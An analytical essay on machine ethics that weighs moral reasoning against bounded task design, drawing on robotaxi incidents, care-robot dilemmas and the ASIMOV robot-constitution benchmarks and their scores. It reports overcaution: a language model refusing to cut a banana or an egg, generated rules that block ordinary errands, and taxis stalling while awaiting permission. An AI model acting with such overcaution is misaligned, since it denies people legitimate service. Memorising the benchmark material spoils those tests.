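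The argument from complexity also has a weakness, because engineers who can't predict how a complicated robot will behave will have trouble predicting its moral reasoning too. Winfield rejects the argument on the grounds that all robots are somewhat unpredictable because the world is, and that moral agents would need tougher testing than other robots before being certified. The Andersons reply that a robot whose behaviour all follows from one learned ethical principle can act well even in situations nobody anticipated, and they say they have observed this in their own projects. Those projects gave the robot a short list of possible actions, though, so they are weak evidence about a robot that could do almost anything.

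The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, restates the argument without this weakness. He thinks the breadth of a robot's knowledge matters, not its unpredictability. A machine that only dispenses cash, or only looks after one kind of patient, can work from a list of facts and responses, and only its programmers need to know the moral reasons behind the list. But a machine that can learn about anything and go anywhere will also learn what hurts people. Rosas thinks it would be unwise to build such a machine without teaching it that hurting people is bad.

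In 2019 Rosas was writing about the future. Language models now have broad knowledge of human affairs, and companies are putting them into robots, so this version of the argument from complexity is now the most serious one. But it is still not a sufficient reason for such a robot to act on its own moral conclusions. A hospital could use a robot that knows a great deal about ethics without giving it the authority to change its task.

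### Trust

Some machine ethicists expect the public to trust robots more if the robots have ethical principles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this confuses trust with reliance. We feel betrayed when a friend lets us down, but only disappointed when a kettle breaks. They ask whether the public should trust the algorithm, its designer or the development process. People could inspect the algorithm, hold the designer to a code of conduct, and certify the process, all without giving the robot any ethics. They also find it inconsistent to call robots too unpredictable to program and then expect people to trust them.

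Defenders of moral reasoning in robots concede that it might not make them more trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan say it could make a robot either more or less trustworthy. A bomb with ethical constraints might not explode when dropped, which makes it harder to rely on than an ordinary one. A care robot whose principles favour a patient's health might deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine. Winfield doubts that moral agents would increase trust, and notes that nobody has run the field trials that would settle the question. He would rather have robots that explain themselves, so that an elderly person could ask "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. A robot with a fixed list of responses could answer that at least as well as a moral reasoner could.

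People may also trust a robot for bad reasons. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context, among other factors, lead people to see machines as moral agents. If a friendly manner is enough to make a robot seem moral, public trust is weak evidence that its moral reasoning is good, and the argument from trust fails.

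### Refusing bad requests

In the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal again. A robot that could judge its owner's requests might refuse, which some researchers give as a reason to build such robots.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that it is often unclear which uses are wrong. In one of their examples, a woman who has had a few drinks is trying to escape a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser won't let it start. In another, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan reply that uncertainty is no reason to prefer a machine that can't consider the question. The simple breathalyser keeps the woman in danger, but a car with some moral judgement might let her drive away.

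But a car that made exceptions would have to judge whether the driver was telling the truth, and drunk drivers would soon learn which lies worked. Its makers could instead add an emergency override that starts the car and alerts the police, which would help the woman without requiring the car to judge her story. Even Poulsen, who supports moral agents in other settings, would never make a breathalyser one, because its main purpose is safety.

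The philosopher Erica Neely, also in Poulsen's group, calls misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral agents, and she says whether a robot should bring the wine depends on what the robot is for. A long-handled grabber picks up a sock or a syringe of heroin in the same way, and few of us would want such a tool to question our choices. A robot that serves as a spare pair of hands should therefore bring the wine. A robot that someone has accepted as a health carer might refuse, but Neely adds that patients may decline treatment and that comfort may matter more to someone who is dying. She thinks a care robot could do its job better if it could consider such things. This leaves little of the general argument from misuse, but there is a narrower case for moral reasoning in care work, where what counts as good service varies from one patient to the next.

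### Better judges than people

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could, since it would be impartial, consistent and tireless. Rosas adds that people often know what is right but favour themselves and their own group, a temptation that designers could leave out of a machine.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody can call a robot a better judge without a standard to judge it by, and philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist or how anyone could know them. A robot that consistently applied the wrong principles would still make the wrong decisions. Good judgement may also need emotions, which robots lack. If people handed over their moral decisions, they might lose the skill of making them, which many philosophers since Aristotle have considered part of a good life.

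Formosa and Ryan reply that we don't need a theory of moral truth to see that thinking is better than not thinking. A driver with a split second before a crash acts on instinct, while a car may have time to compare the options. This is true, but the car's makers had years to compare them. If they worked out how the car should choose and tested the result, its advantage over the driver comes from their planning and its fast processor, and doesn't show that the car is a better moral judge than its makers.

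Winfield goes further than the critics, saying his experiments showed that it is "a fallacy" to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people, and that real moral reasoning would need something like human-level intelligence. His robot dithered between two rescues and did worse than most people would, but it was very simple, so its failure can't show what a much more capable machine would do. The claim that robots would be better judges is still unproven, and nobody should deploy one on that basis.

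The last of the seven reasons is that people will learn about morality by trying to build moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that people don't reason by applying ethical theories, so programming the theories won't explain human morality. Formosa and Ryan point to the principle of medical ethics that the Andersons say they discovered, and suggest that attempts to build moral machines could help settle whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm. This reason survives the objection, but it justifies only research, which it still motivates. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) names a better understanding of morality as one of the field's two aims, along with safer AI agents.

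### Servants, owners and blame

Bryson and Amanda Sharkey have their own objections to moral machines. Bryson argues that people will own robots and decide what they can do, so people are responsible for them, and designers should keep robots as instruments and intentionally avoid making them moral agents. Others have turned this into an objection about slavery, arguing that it would be wrong to own a robot that was a moral agent, and that the purpose of having robots is for them to work for us.

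Formosa and Ryan answer that whether owning a robot wrongs it depends on the kind of robot. The car in their example, which swerves towards the smaller group of pedestrians, has no feelings or wishes, so owning it does not wrong it. The objection would apply to conscious machines, which they do not propose to build.

Sharkey argues in a 2017 paper that people can't pass their responsibility on to a machine, however independently it runs, because they built and trained it. She also argues that words like "moral" don't properly apply to a machine's decisions, because it doesn't care about human lives and only acts as if it did. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, summarises both arguments.

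Sharkey's first point is less secure than the second. Neely notes that the main ethical theories don't require a moral agent to have feelings. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that several of the capacities moral agency requires, including the ability to respond to moral reasons, don't depend on consciousness. Much also depends on what people mean by "artificial moral agent". According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several writers use the term in an undemanding sense borrowed from software engineering, which doesn't raise questions about the machine's rights and responsibilities. Fossa says he means only a tool that works within moral constraints chosen by people, and he doubts that Bryson would object to that. Sharkey's first point may therefore be an objection only to the term.

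Her second point is harder to answer. People already tend to blame robots, and Murphy and Woods feared that manufacturers would too. Formosa and Ryan treat responsibility as a practical problem that regulation can solve. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even though the owner doesn't fully control the dog, and it could similarly make manufacturers or owners answer for their robots. They admit that victims who want a particular person punished may not be satisfied with an insurance payment. Their solution works, but it does so by keeping responsibility with people, as Bryson and Sharkey want. It also gives the robot's makers a strong reason to prefer decisions they can explain in court.

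### Whose morality?

Another objection is that people disagree about ethics, so nobody can say which theory a moral robot should follow. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens thinks this defeats the whole project.

Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about many moral questions. Every plausible moral theory forbids killing for fun, and people broadly agree on the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics. Where people disagree, they still have to act, and so would a robot. Formosa and Ryan conclude that disagreement affects how to build moral agents but not whether to build them.

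The comparison with people leaves out a difference in scale. If one nurse has odd views about when to override a patient, other nurses may disagree and can object. There may be no such check if a manufacturer gives the same views to ten thousand robots. Reiter and colleagues call a related danger "normative lock-in", in which the values designers program into machines stay fixed while society's values change.

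But the limits on bounded robots also impose contested choices on many people, such as the assumed walking speed. The objection from disagreement applies to both approaches, so it isn't a reason to prefer either. One advantage of bounded tasks is that outsiders can read a number in a standard and argue for a different one. They could do the same with a short written principle like the Andersons', but less easily with values a machine has learned from data.

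Choosing a single moral theory doesn't help much. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* turns Immanuel Kant's test, whether everyone could act on the same rule, into a formal logic that a machine can reason with. Nobody then has to list every moral intuition separately, but anyone who rejects Kant's theory will reject the machine's conclusions too.

### A ban on selling them

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by proposing a moratorium on selling robots that are said to have ethical reasoning skills. Academics could keep studying the subject while the ban protected the public.

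Winfield replied that this was premature, because nobody had started developing such robots commercially. He wants public consultation before anyone sells one, and stricter regulation afterwards than other robots face. The journal that had published the proposal also published objections to it in 2020. If the worry is that customers will think a robot cares about them, there are milder remedies than a ban. A ban would also restrict buyers who understand what they are getting, and engineers who want to make such machines for a living. The breathalyser that traps the woman in her driveway does no moral reasoning, so it is a poor reason to ban robots that do.

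A simpler problem with the proposed moratorium is that it covers only what a company claims. A manufacturer could legally sell the same robot after removing the word "ethical" from the brochure. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins might welcome that, since much of their complaint is about language, but the robot would still make the same decisions. The moratorium makes sense as a rule against misleading advertising, but it would do little to control what robots do.

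Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, makes a better case for caution. He doesn't oppose research, but he fears what businesses would do with half-finished results. A chief executive might buy software that copies their own moral views and makes decisions in every branch of the company, leaving no junior manager who could object. Or people might use a "moral calculator" for help with hard choices, then stop checking its answers because checking takes time. Their own moral thinking would gradually shrink to what the calculator could handle. These are thought experiments without supporting data, but neither depends on the robot making an obvious mistake, and a safety test wouldn't detect either problem.

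### Moral reasoning within a narrow field

Reiter and colleagues surveyed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and counted one in favour of artificial moral agents, two against and seven neutral. The paper in favour is by Formosa and Ryan, and the two against are by Sharkey and by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, so the count mostly reflects the dispute described here. A single reviewer chose the papers, and they don't include the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, all eight of whom support research on moral agents. Reiter and colleagues suggest that such machines may be most suitable as aids to human ethical reasoning, with people still making the decisions.

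Formosa and Ryan want to ask which kind of moral agent would suit which job, instead of arguing about moral agents in general. To do this, they distinguish domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones, which could deal even with moral situations that nobody designed them for, and there are many degrees in between. Several objections apply mainly to agents near the general-purpose end. For example, a robot that only weighs reasons for and against reminding someone about a pill doesn't need human-level intelligence and won't raise questions about slavery.

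People on both sides can accept a domain-specific agent. Poulsen gives the example of a self-driving wheelchair. If its user gets impatient, the wheelchair can hand over control to respect the user's independence, but it takes control back when the user is about to hit something. Safety always comes first, and the user's wishes count only within its limits. Sison and Redín deny that any such machine is really moral, since it can choose how to reach a goal but not the goal itself, yet they accept that people should decide case by case how to use it. A defender of bounded tasks could say much the same, as long as people choose the field, the duties and the limits.

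The best remaining argument for moral robots is that somebody may need help when no person can be reached and no designer foresaw the problem. The compromise, a domain-specific agent, is least useful in that situation, because its designers had to foresee the kind of problem to choose its field. Scheutz notes that a robot must first recognise that a situation is morally charged. A robot with a good principle about refused medicine may not recognise a patient on the floor as a moral problem.

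## Situations that a task limit does not settle

Designers who limit a robot's task can overlook moral problems too. The best-documented examples involve driverless taxis, because they operate in public under limits and fallbacks that engineers chose in advance, and regulators make the companies explain what went wrong.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from investigators' reports. The taxi braked too late, hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software never registered that she was underneath, and a twentieth of a second later the taxi set off again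 to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet and might have continued for 100, but a wheel began to slip and the software stopped the car.

Pulling over was a safe fallback, meant to get the car out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose a response to each collision according to who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would often pull over and sometimes stay where it was. This time the software classified the impact as a side-on collision and selected the wrong response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur in this way once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles would have between one and ten such collisions.

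A general moral rule would probably not have helped. A car that obeyed Asimov's First Law would also have pulled over, because its software hadn't detected anyone underneath. A defender of moral rules could reply that a better rule would make the car allow for what its software might have missed. The car had braked because its software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person, yet it then moved off as if that possibility had been ruled out. If there was even a small chance that someone was under the car, blocking a lane for a few minutes was clearly better than driving on. But engineers could have worked this out when they designed the software, and they did work it out afterwards. Cruise says that with its updated software the car would have stayed where it was.

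Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

### Cars that waited for permission

Waiting for permission can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, and some taxis sat at junctions and added to the jams.

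In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though not all of these were at dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the power cut. (It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.)

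Remote help works badly when every car needs it at once. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 9 arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 12 minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car.

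The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake or a fire. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers who deal with one car at a time may struggle to clear a jam.

A car with a rule to prevent harm might have driven on to let an ambulance through, if it had detected one. But for any single car, waiting a little longer for an answer was reasonable, and it had no way to detect how many others were doing the same, though someone watching the whole fleet could. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send requests less often. In effect, it loosened a limit by relaxing checks that it had introduced "out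 of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was still using with a much larger fleet.

Neither moving nor staying put is a safe default for a self-driving car, because Cruise's car was wrong to move and Waymo's cars were wrong not to. Makers have to decide which response suits which situation, and the car has to recognise the situation correctly.

### How a car shares out risk

Most journeys involve no crash or power cut, but a car's makers still have to decide how fast it should approach a crossing where parked vehicles hide the pavement. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that ethicists too easily overlook such decisions.

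A car that needs half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second can stop within about 9 metres from 30 kilometres an hour, and within about 21 metres from 50. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at about 44 kilometres an hour. The higher speed saves the passengers 48 seconds per kilometre, but the child bears most of the risk.

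A car's position in its lane also divides risk between people. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer, but it gets closer to oncoming traffic, which makes its own passengers and the people in oncoming cars slightly less safe. Koopman notes that Cruise's car shifted to the right of its lane a few seconds before the crash, possibly because the pedestrian was standing in the next lane.

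Human drivers make these choices by feel. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich gives two reasons why makers of driverless cars can't. They have to define "slow down" exactly, and their choice will apply to every car they make at every crossing, so "Algorithms become policy." Copying human drivers wouldn't solve the problem, because human drivers treat people unequally. He cites research in Portland which found that black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross than white pedestrians, and that twice as many cars passed them first.

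Companies may also have a financial reason to treat people unequally. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependents lose. A company could therefore reduce its payouts by having its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

General moral rules don't help much in choosing the car's speed. A rule to prevent harm would limit the car to walking pace, since at any higher speed it may hit a child who runs out at the last second. A rule to value everyone's safety equally doesn't yield a speed until somebody decides how much delay is worth how much risk. Himmelreich considers this a political question, which people who disagree about values have to settle together. Bounded task design does produce a speed, but at present engineers usually choose it.

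### Crash dilemmas and the German rules

Public debate has concentrated on a different problem, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car's software must determine whom it hits. Philosophers call such situations trolley cases, after a thought experiment about a runaway tram. Basl and Behrends say that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated both public and academic discussion (*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*).

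Himmelreich doubts that such cases can tell engineers much. A car that can't avoid a crash has often lost the control it would need to choose a victim. The cases also assume that the outcome of each option is known, while a real car has only probabilities. He concedes that dilemmas will eventually happen if cars drive enough miles, and that the software will then do one thing or another. So makers need some policy for them, but it will affect far fewer people than the policy on how fast cars drive at crossings.

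Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, to write ethical rules. The commission (2017) wanted makers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by limiting cars to traffic environments they can control, which amounts to bounded task design. If harm is unavoidable, a car must put human life before animals and property. The commission ruled out any choice between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also ruled out sacrificing one person to save several others, and said that those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. It thought nobody could program a real choice between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical question.

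The commission did say that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, a member explains how this differs from shooting down a hijacked plane, which Germany's constitutional court had forbidden. The people on the plane are identifiable, but programmers don't know who the victims of a future crash will be. The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the risk for everyone. Its members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can't save them all.

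The comparison with vaccination holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, and everyday driving could easily fail to meet that condition. Suppose human drivers in some city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, which gives the "positive balance of risks" that the commission required before a government licenses such cars, but pedestrian deaths would rise from 20 to 30. The commission did ask for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable people, but it did not say how much slower a car should go to protect them.

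Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives the highest priority to human life and forbids any weighting by personal characteristics, according to the Library of Congress (2021). Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas.

### Refusing medicine and going for a walk

Care robots also have to deal with people who choose to put themselves at risk. In The Conversation, Tom Sorell imagines an older person who wants to take a steep walk and would rather live with the after-effects of a fall than be constantly watched. Asimov's First Law would require a robot to interfere. Sorell thinks this is the wrong rule for a robot meant to help people live independently. If a competent adult's decision leads only to minor injury, he wants the robot to respect it and not stop the person or tell anyone.

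The objection to the First Law is right, but Sorell's own limit is hard to apply. Nobody knows before a walk whether a fall would cause a bruise or a broken hip. A limit based on the likely injury requires the robot to estimate probabilities, while one based on the worst possible injury rules out most walks. Someone also has to judge whether the person is competent.

A task limit settles only part of what a care robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. The German commission compared a robot that lays out a patient's pills with one that forces the patient to take them, and considered the second incompatible with human autonomy. The makers can define the task as bringing the pills without ever using force, but they still have to decide what the robot does after a refusal. The Andersons' reminder robot would email a doctor if the stakes were high enough, whereas Sorell would have a robot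 not report a competent adult's minor risks. Reporting every refusal would make the robot an informer, but never reporting any could leave a confused patient without insulin for days.

A general rule to respect people's choices would fail the confused patient, just as the First Law fails the walker. Letting the person who lives with the robot set some of its limits might help more. While she is well, she could decide which refusals the robot reports and to whom, much as people appoint a relative to make medical decisions for them. This won't cover everything, since her wishes may change just as her judgement starts to fail, but the person most affected would make the decision.

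### Passing someone who has collapsed

A delivery robot comes to a man who has collapsed on the pavement. Its instructions treat pedestrians only as obstacles, so it goes around him at the correct distance and completes its delivery. It has stayed within all its limits, but most people would still think something had gone badly wrong.

Asimov's inaction clause gives the right answer here, but a robot can follow it only if it detects the emergency. Cruise's car is a discouraging precedent. Its camera recorded the first collision, a few feet away. Almost two seconds before that collision, the software had predicted paths for the other car and the woman that could intersect. But it didn't check whether the two might collide, so the prediction didn't affect how it drove.

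False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots passes 10,000 people a day who are sitting or lying on the ground, 10 of whom need help. A detector that catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will raise 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones, more than an ambulance service would want to receive. A remote worker could instead check each alarm by looking through the camera and asking whether the person is all right. At a minute per alarm, this would take about eight and a half hours a day. People who sleep on the street may also not want a robot to film and question them.

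A pavement robot will predictably meet someone who has collapsed sooner or later, and a company could probably make rescue part of the robot's task by paying for a few extra staff. If the company leaves this case out, the reason may be that the person isn't its customer and helping would delay the pizza delivery.

A general moral rule is still better for emergencies that nobody listed, such as a child on thin ice. But a small delivery robot can't do much except call someone, so its makers could get most of the benefit from the instruction "if anyone seems to be in danger, contact a person". To follow it, the robot would need to recognize a fairly wide range of dangers, but it wouldn't need the authority to do anything except call.

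### Who made the decision

Setting a task limit involves moral decisions, even when the people who set it think of it as engineering. Waymo's staff decided years before the power cut how cautious a car should be at a dark junction. Whoever was waiting for the delayed ambulance had no say in that decision and may not have known about it.

Defenders of bounded tasks answer that these decisions at least leave somebody accountable, and the German commission agreed that accountability passes from the driver to manufacturers, operators and public authorities. This accountability only works if the company is open about what happened. In a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's representatives meant to let a video "speak for itself" and didn't mention the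 dragging aloud. A poor internet connection probably stopped some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026, but wouldn't say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Moral reasoning in the cars wouldn't have fixed this, because the same companies would have designed the reasoning and would still have held the recordings.

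### Three remedies

When a task limit does not settle a situation, the makers can narrow the task further, have the robot hand over to a person, or give the robot moral reasoning for that one field.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the task | Lost service, and sometimes special infrastructure | Conditions change while the robot is already at work |
| Hand over to a person | Staff, communications and waiting | Nobody answers, or the answer comes too late |
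| Add moral reasoning for one field | Development and testing | The robot misreads the situation, or doesn't recognise that its principles apply |

Narrowing a robot's task works best where people can build the limit into its surroundings. A review of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that lifts face no trolley problems, because their enclosed shafts keep people out of the way. Such limits are harder to build into a street. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. on the day of the power cut, but the cars already out still had to get through the dark junctions to reach their depots. Narrowing also deprives people of a service they needed. If a care robot may not handle medicine, it will never mishandle a patient's refusal to take it, but it also won't help patients remember their pills.

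Handing over to a person suits problems that can wait a few minutes, such as a refused pill or possibly the man on the pavement. A car that moves off a twentieth of a second after a crash leaves no time for that, unless its makers have it stay still until somebody answers. The German commission wanted makers to design cars that almost never need to hand over abruptly to a driver and that reach a "safe condition" by themselves in an emergency. It left others to define that condition, which both San Francisco cases suggest is the hard part. A company that relies on remote staff needs enough of them for its worst day and a plan for network failures.

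The same review suggests that a morality for special-purpose robots may be easier to build than a general one modelled on human ethics. Care is still the most promising field for this kind of morality. It would have helped Cruise little, because the company's software misread what had happened. A special-purpose morality is also the hardest remedy for outsiders to check. A city can set a maximum response time for a company's remote staff, but doctors and relatives often disagree about the right response to a patient's refusal.

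## Written rules for robots run by language models

In 2009, roboticists gave a reason for not building Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues quote the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) to show how much has changed. Companies now run robots with AI models that read English and interpret camera images, so anyone can give such a robot Asimov's laws by pasting them into its instructions.

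The same models let one robot attempt almost any chore. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that talks to people, plans the steps of a task and passes each step to a second model, which turns words and images into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can and puts it away, though nobody programmed it for that errand. Its owner could also ask it to do something dangerous, such as carry a kitchen knife to a child.

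Robots run by language models pose a problem for both views. Engineers who limit a robot's task start by stating what the robot is for, and they have very little to analyse if the answer is "whatever its owner asks". Supporters of moral rules now have a machine that can read the rules, but they can't trace how it applies them the way Weld and Etzioni could with their planner.

### How a robot constitution works

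A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the robot's makers put at the start of the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. In the version that Sermanet and colleagues tested, the model also receives a picture of the scene, a sentence or two about the robot's situation, and an instruction. It then answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The researchers can also ask it for a reason, a safer instruction, and the number of the relevant rule.

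In one example, the model plays a robot chef that is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. It answers that this would break a rule about fire hazards and suggests turning the stove off first.

The method addresses semantic safety, which depends on what things are. A robot arm can obey every speed and distance limit and still put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. No engineer could list all such mistakes, but a model trained on a large part of the internet will recognise many of them.

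A constitution could help the patient on the hospital floor. One that Sermanet and colleagues generated requires the robot to raise the alarm or get help when it notices danger. But a robot that checks its instruction only once, while still in the pharmacy, will find nothing wrong with "take this to ward 4". To notice the patient, it has to repeat the check in the corridor with a new image.

### Turning accidents into questions

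Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 to measure how well models judge such cases. Sermanet and colleagues made many of the questions from ordinary video frames of homes and offices. They used one AI model to propose a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator to add it to the picture. The first model then generated several settings for the picture, with good and bad instructions for each setting. For example, cutting the leg off a table with the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but is wrong for a robot butler.

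A second set of questions came from injury reports collected at about 100 American hospitals. A model rewrote these reports as scenes told by the person about to get hurt, such as a man slicing carrots who might forget to use the guard. These questions test knowledge of household dangers more than they test robot behaviour. A third set contains moral dilemmas, some from science fiction, including one about an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible.

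The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that match the human labels, so guessing scores about 50%.

The researchers generated constitutions from the same kind of material. For each dangerous scene, the model wrote rules that would have prevented the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A merging step then went through thousands of these rules and added each one to a final list only if the list didn't already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict.

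The researchers also used a model to amend the rules automatically. The model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, adds wording to deal with that case, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

Some of the generated rules were silly, such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", which would stop a delivery robot from opening doors on its own. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review and edit any constitution before using it, and that some hospitals might want the rule about door handles.

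### How Asimov's laws scored

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and tested each under two conditions. In the normal condition, the model just answered the questions. In the flipped condition, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly, to imitate a robot whose underlying model has gone wrong. The headline scores are averages of the two conditions.

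| Constitution | Normal | Flipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended 10 times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Hippocratic oath | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Nine short principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended 5 times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
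| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Asimov's laws scored fairly well, considering how badly they work as a procedure. Gemini did not follow them as a procedure, which would have meant rejecting nearly every errand. It evidently treated them as a reminder to be careful with people. Most of its score came from its existing judgment, since the laws added only 1.5 points in the normal condition. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored slightly higher than the laws.

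The best result, 84.3%, also depends heavily on the flipped condition. In the normal condition, the winning constitution scored about four points higher than no constitution. That comparison is uneven, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Choosing the winner from 339 candidates on the same questions also inflates its score slightly.

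Amendments helped some constitutions and hurt others. Five rounds raised the list of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but Asimov's laws got worse after a single round and ended more than seven points below where they started. Constitutions that are amended automatically therefore have to be tested again.

Short constitutions can do very well in the normal condition, but they depend on the model's idea of what is good, so they do badly when that idea is reversed. Longer ones generally held up better. Sermanet and colleagues think this is because long lists contain more specific rules, such as "Do not exit the fenced area", which a model can apply without a sense of right and wrong.

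That rule is a task limit, and a safety engineer could have written it. The experiment therefore gives some support to bounded task design, because written rules seem to work best with a bad model when they leave it little to judge. The evidence is weak, though, because amendments changed both the length and the content of the lists at once. The winning constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, and the model has to process all of it for every question. A list of 32 rules with 12,545 characters scored 82.3%, which seems a much better trade-off.

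Language models can also misapply specific rules. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and refused to let someone cut an egg, which it counted as a living thing.

Anthropic has chosen a third option, explaining the reasons for rules. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the company's general-access Claude models should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety (not undermining human oversight) first and ethics second. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it can shape the model's judgement as well as instruct it. A model that knows why a rule protects fragile things should be able to judge how the rule applies to a banana. But an inspector would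 find it harder to check whether a robot had complied with a reason than with a rule, and nobody has yet shown how well this approach works for robots. The nine principles in the table are an earlier and much shorter Anthropic list.

### Limits on a particular body

A robot must also stay within its physical limits. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds a test of whether a model respects them. The model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm, needs both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and can't lift more than 20. Given a picture, it then points to the objects the robot may pick up. Other limits concern the shape of the gripper, the space the robot may move in, and the temperature of what it touches. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation.

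These rules use numbers and no moral vocabulary, as defenders of bounded tasks prefer, yet the leading models of September 2025 often broke them. Jindal and colleagues found violation rates from 38.6% to 75%. The models had particular trouble with grippers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places when asked where a simple clamp should grasp an object to keep the object from swinging round and falling out.

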